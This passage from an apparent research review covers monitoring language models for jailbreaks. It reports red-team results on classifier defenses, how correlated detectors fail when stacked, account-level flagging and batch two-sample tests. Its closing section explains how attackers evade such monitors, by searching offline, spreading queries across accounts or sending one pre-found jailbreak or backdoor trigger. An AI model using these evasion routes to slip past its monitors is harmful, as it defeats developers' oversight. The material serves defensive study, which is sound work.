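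Red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Production requests refused |
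|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system, no one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions in that much detail. The system needed little extra compute because the probe reused activations the model had already computed and sent only 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind independently arrived at a similar design for Gemini.

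Finding only one vulnerability in the production system doesn't show that it is more robust than the others. At the last-generation rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result also depends on who attacks. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

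Even so, this is much stronger evidence of practical robustness than any test of a benign-only detector discussed so far. The system faced people who adapted to its answers, and it refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. MTK, by contrast, caught 19% of known GCG jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.1%. The comparison is not controlled, because Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject that their developers could describe in advance, and detecting attacks that nobody has described is harder.

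### When stacking detectors helps

A developer can run two detectors and block any request that either one flags, so that an attack gets through only if both miss it. If the detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same inputs. For two detectors that each miss 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

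| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the correlation is 1, the extra detector catches nothing new but can still add false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless requests may together flag up to 2%.

Detectors' misses can be correlated even if the detectors work in unrelated ways, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all attacks are hard, and each detector misses 40% of the hard ones and none of the rest, so each misses 20% overall. If their misses on hard attacks are independent, both detectors miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of all attacks, twice the 4% expected from multiplying 20% by 20%.

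In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B fail on the same requests. They ran an automated attack on each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations between these results ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the attack with no safeguard also correlated, at 0.62. After adjusting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that these safeguards share weaknesses beyond the difficulty of the requests.

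A developer cannot put those correlations into the formula because the attack used a different prompt for each safeguard, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked whole stacks. In every comparison precise enough to be informative, more attacks got through than the separate measurements implied. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

Most of the protection came from the guard model, which cut attack success from 74% to 3%, though a different type of attack succeeded in 19% of attempts. A likelihood filter with a threshold set using benign instructions blocked every prompt with a known machine-generated suffix but none of the fluent prompts from the adaptive attack.

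Stacking probably works best when the detectors use different information. Feng and colleagues' ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single model because the five models' outputs were so similar. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier had less correlated scores than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe and the classifier also stopped more recorded attacks, although the researchers chose the weighting on the test data. A benign-only detector might therefore be useful as one member of a stack. But low correlation on recorded attacks does not rule out a prompt that passes every detector.

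### Watching one account over time

An attacker who searches for such a prompt usually fails many times first. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker fails 99 times on average before the first success. Many of these failures will trigger flags, and a developer who records them can act on the pattern.

Suppose a detector performs poorly on single requests, flagging 1% of harmless requests and only 50% of attacks. The developer investigates any account with at least five flags in 20 requests. If flags are independent, this rule catches 99.4% of accounts that send 20 attacks and flags only about one ordinary account in 700,000. In practice, false alarms are not independent, because someone who writes about computer security all day may trigger the same detector repeatedly. The rule would therefore flag more ordinary accounts than the calculation suggests, but it would still have a large advantage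 over judging one request at a time.

Counting flagged requests works only if the detector catches a reasonable fraction of attacks. A batch-level test can work without flags by checking whether a set of requests, taken as a whole, differs from ordinary traffic.

### The two-sample test step by step

Statisticians call such a comparison a two-sample test. T3's recall and coverage features worked partly in this way. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, from 2026, proposes the test as a deliberate supplement to detectors that judge one request at a time. It needs attack-free reference data but no attack examples. A test of this type has five steps:

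1. The developer runs attack-free reference requests through the model and stores the activations.
2. The developer does the same for a batch of new requests.
3. The test searches for regions of activation space where new requests are more or less common than reference requests, and summarizes the difference in one number, the test statistic.
4. The developer repeats the whole procedure on many attack-free batches. A new batch raises an alarm if its statistic is higher than, say, 99% of theirs.
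5. The developer inspects the requests in the regions that contributed most.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, give a complete example of an adaptive test, called SparKer. It learns a function f(x) that estimates the logarithm of how much more common x is in the new batch than in the reference data. The statistic is the highest value that the learned function can give to

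2 [Σ f(x) over the batch − w Σ (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference data],

where w is the size of the batch divided by the size of the reference set. SparKer builds f from a few bell-shaped bumps. They start wide, then narrow and move toward regions where the two samples disagree.

For example, suppose the batch and the reference set each contain 1,000 requests, and one region holds 10 reference requests but 30 new ones. The best value of f in that region is log 3, and the statistic is 2 × (30 log 3 − 10 × 2) ≈ 25.9. If the region held 14 new requests instead, which could easily happen by chance, the statistic would be only about 1.4.

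A flexible test will always find some region where two samples differ by chance, so a developer needs the attack-free batches in step 4 to interpret the statistic. Grosso and colleagues retrain the bumps on every such batch so that the threshold accounts for these chance differences. A developer who tests one batch an hour with a 1% false alarm rate per batch should expect a false alarm about every four days. To set a threshold for a rate of one in 10,000, the developer needs at least 10,000 attack-free batches.

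### Dilution by ordinary traffic

Attacks are harder to find when they are a small part of the batch. Suppose attacks differ from benign requests by two standard deviations in a known direction. A detector that judges each request alone would catch 37% of them at an FPR of 1%. In a batch of n requests with a share a of attacks, the average shifts by 2a standard deviations. Its standard error is about 1/√n standard deviations, so the shift is 2a√n standard errors. A test with a 1% false alarm rate needs a shift of about four standard errors to detect the attacks 95% of the time.

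| Share of attacks | Requests needed in the batch | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| 1% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 4,000,000 | 4,000 |

When attacks are ten times rarer, the batch must be a hundred times larger. This calculation assumes a very large reference set. A test that has to search for the direction needs even more data. Grouping requests by account or topic can help because it raises the share of attacks in some batches.

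Large batches also make the test sensitive to harmless changes. If 1% of users start writing in a new language and their activations move by the same amount, the test will detect that too in a batch of 40,000. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) addresses this general problem by using outlier scores to test whether new data are substantially worse than the reference data, instead of whether the two are equal. This reduces alarms over trivial differences, but the outlier score still has to rank attacks above harmless new inputs.

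The 2026 test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3. The jailbreaks split into two groups in activation space, direct requests and requests inside an elaborate frame. Benign prompts split the same way, so an increase in elaborate but harmless prompts might also set off the test. Outperforming other tests does not by itself show how rare attacks can be in live traffic before the method fails to detect them.

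### What gets past batch monitoring

Batch monitoring is weakest against attackers who need few queries. Someone who already has a working jailbreak, or who planted a backdoor and knows the trigger, may send only one request, which leaves no pattern to find.

Attackers can also prepare offline, for example on a private copy of a detector such as T3, where the developer cannot see them searching.

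Attackers can also weaken monitoring by spreading their queries across many accounts. Each account then has too few flags to stand out, and in a test on all traffic together, other users' queries dilute the attacker's. The developer may still be able to link the accounts through payment details or similar wording.

For prompt injection, the account that triggers the flags usually belongs to the victim, so suspending it would punish the wrong person. Grouping tool outputs by source makes more sense, since one malicious web page may reach many users' agents.

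Even when the test works, it may detect an attack too late to stop it. A batch is complete only after the model has received all its requests, and by then the model may have answered the one that succeeded. Batch monitoring can help a developer close an account, investigate a new attack method or update a detector, but a separate defense has to block individual requests.
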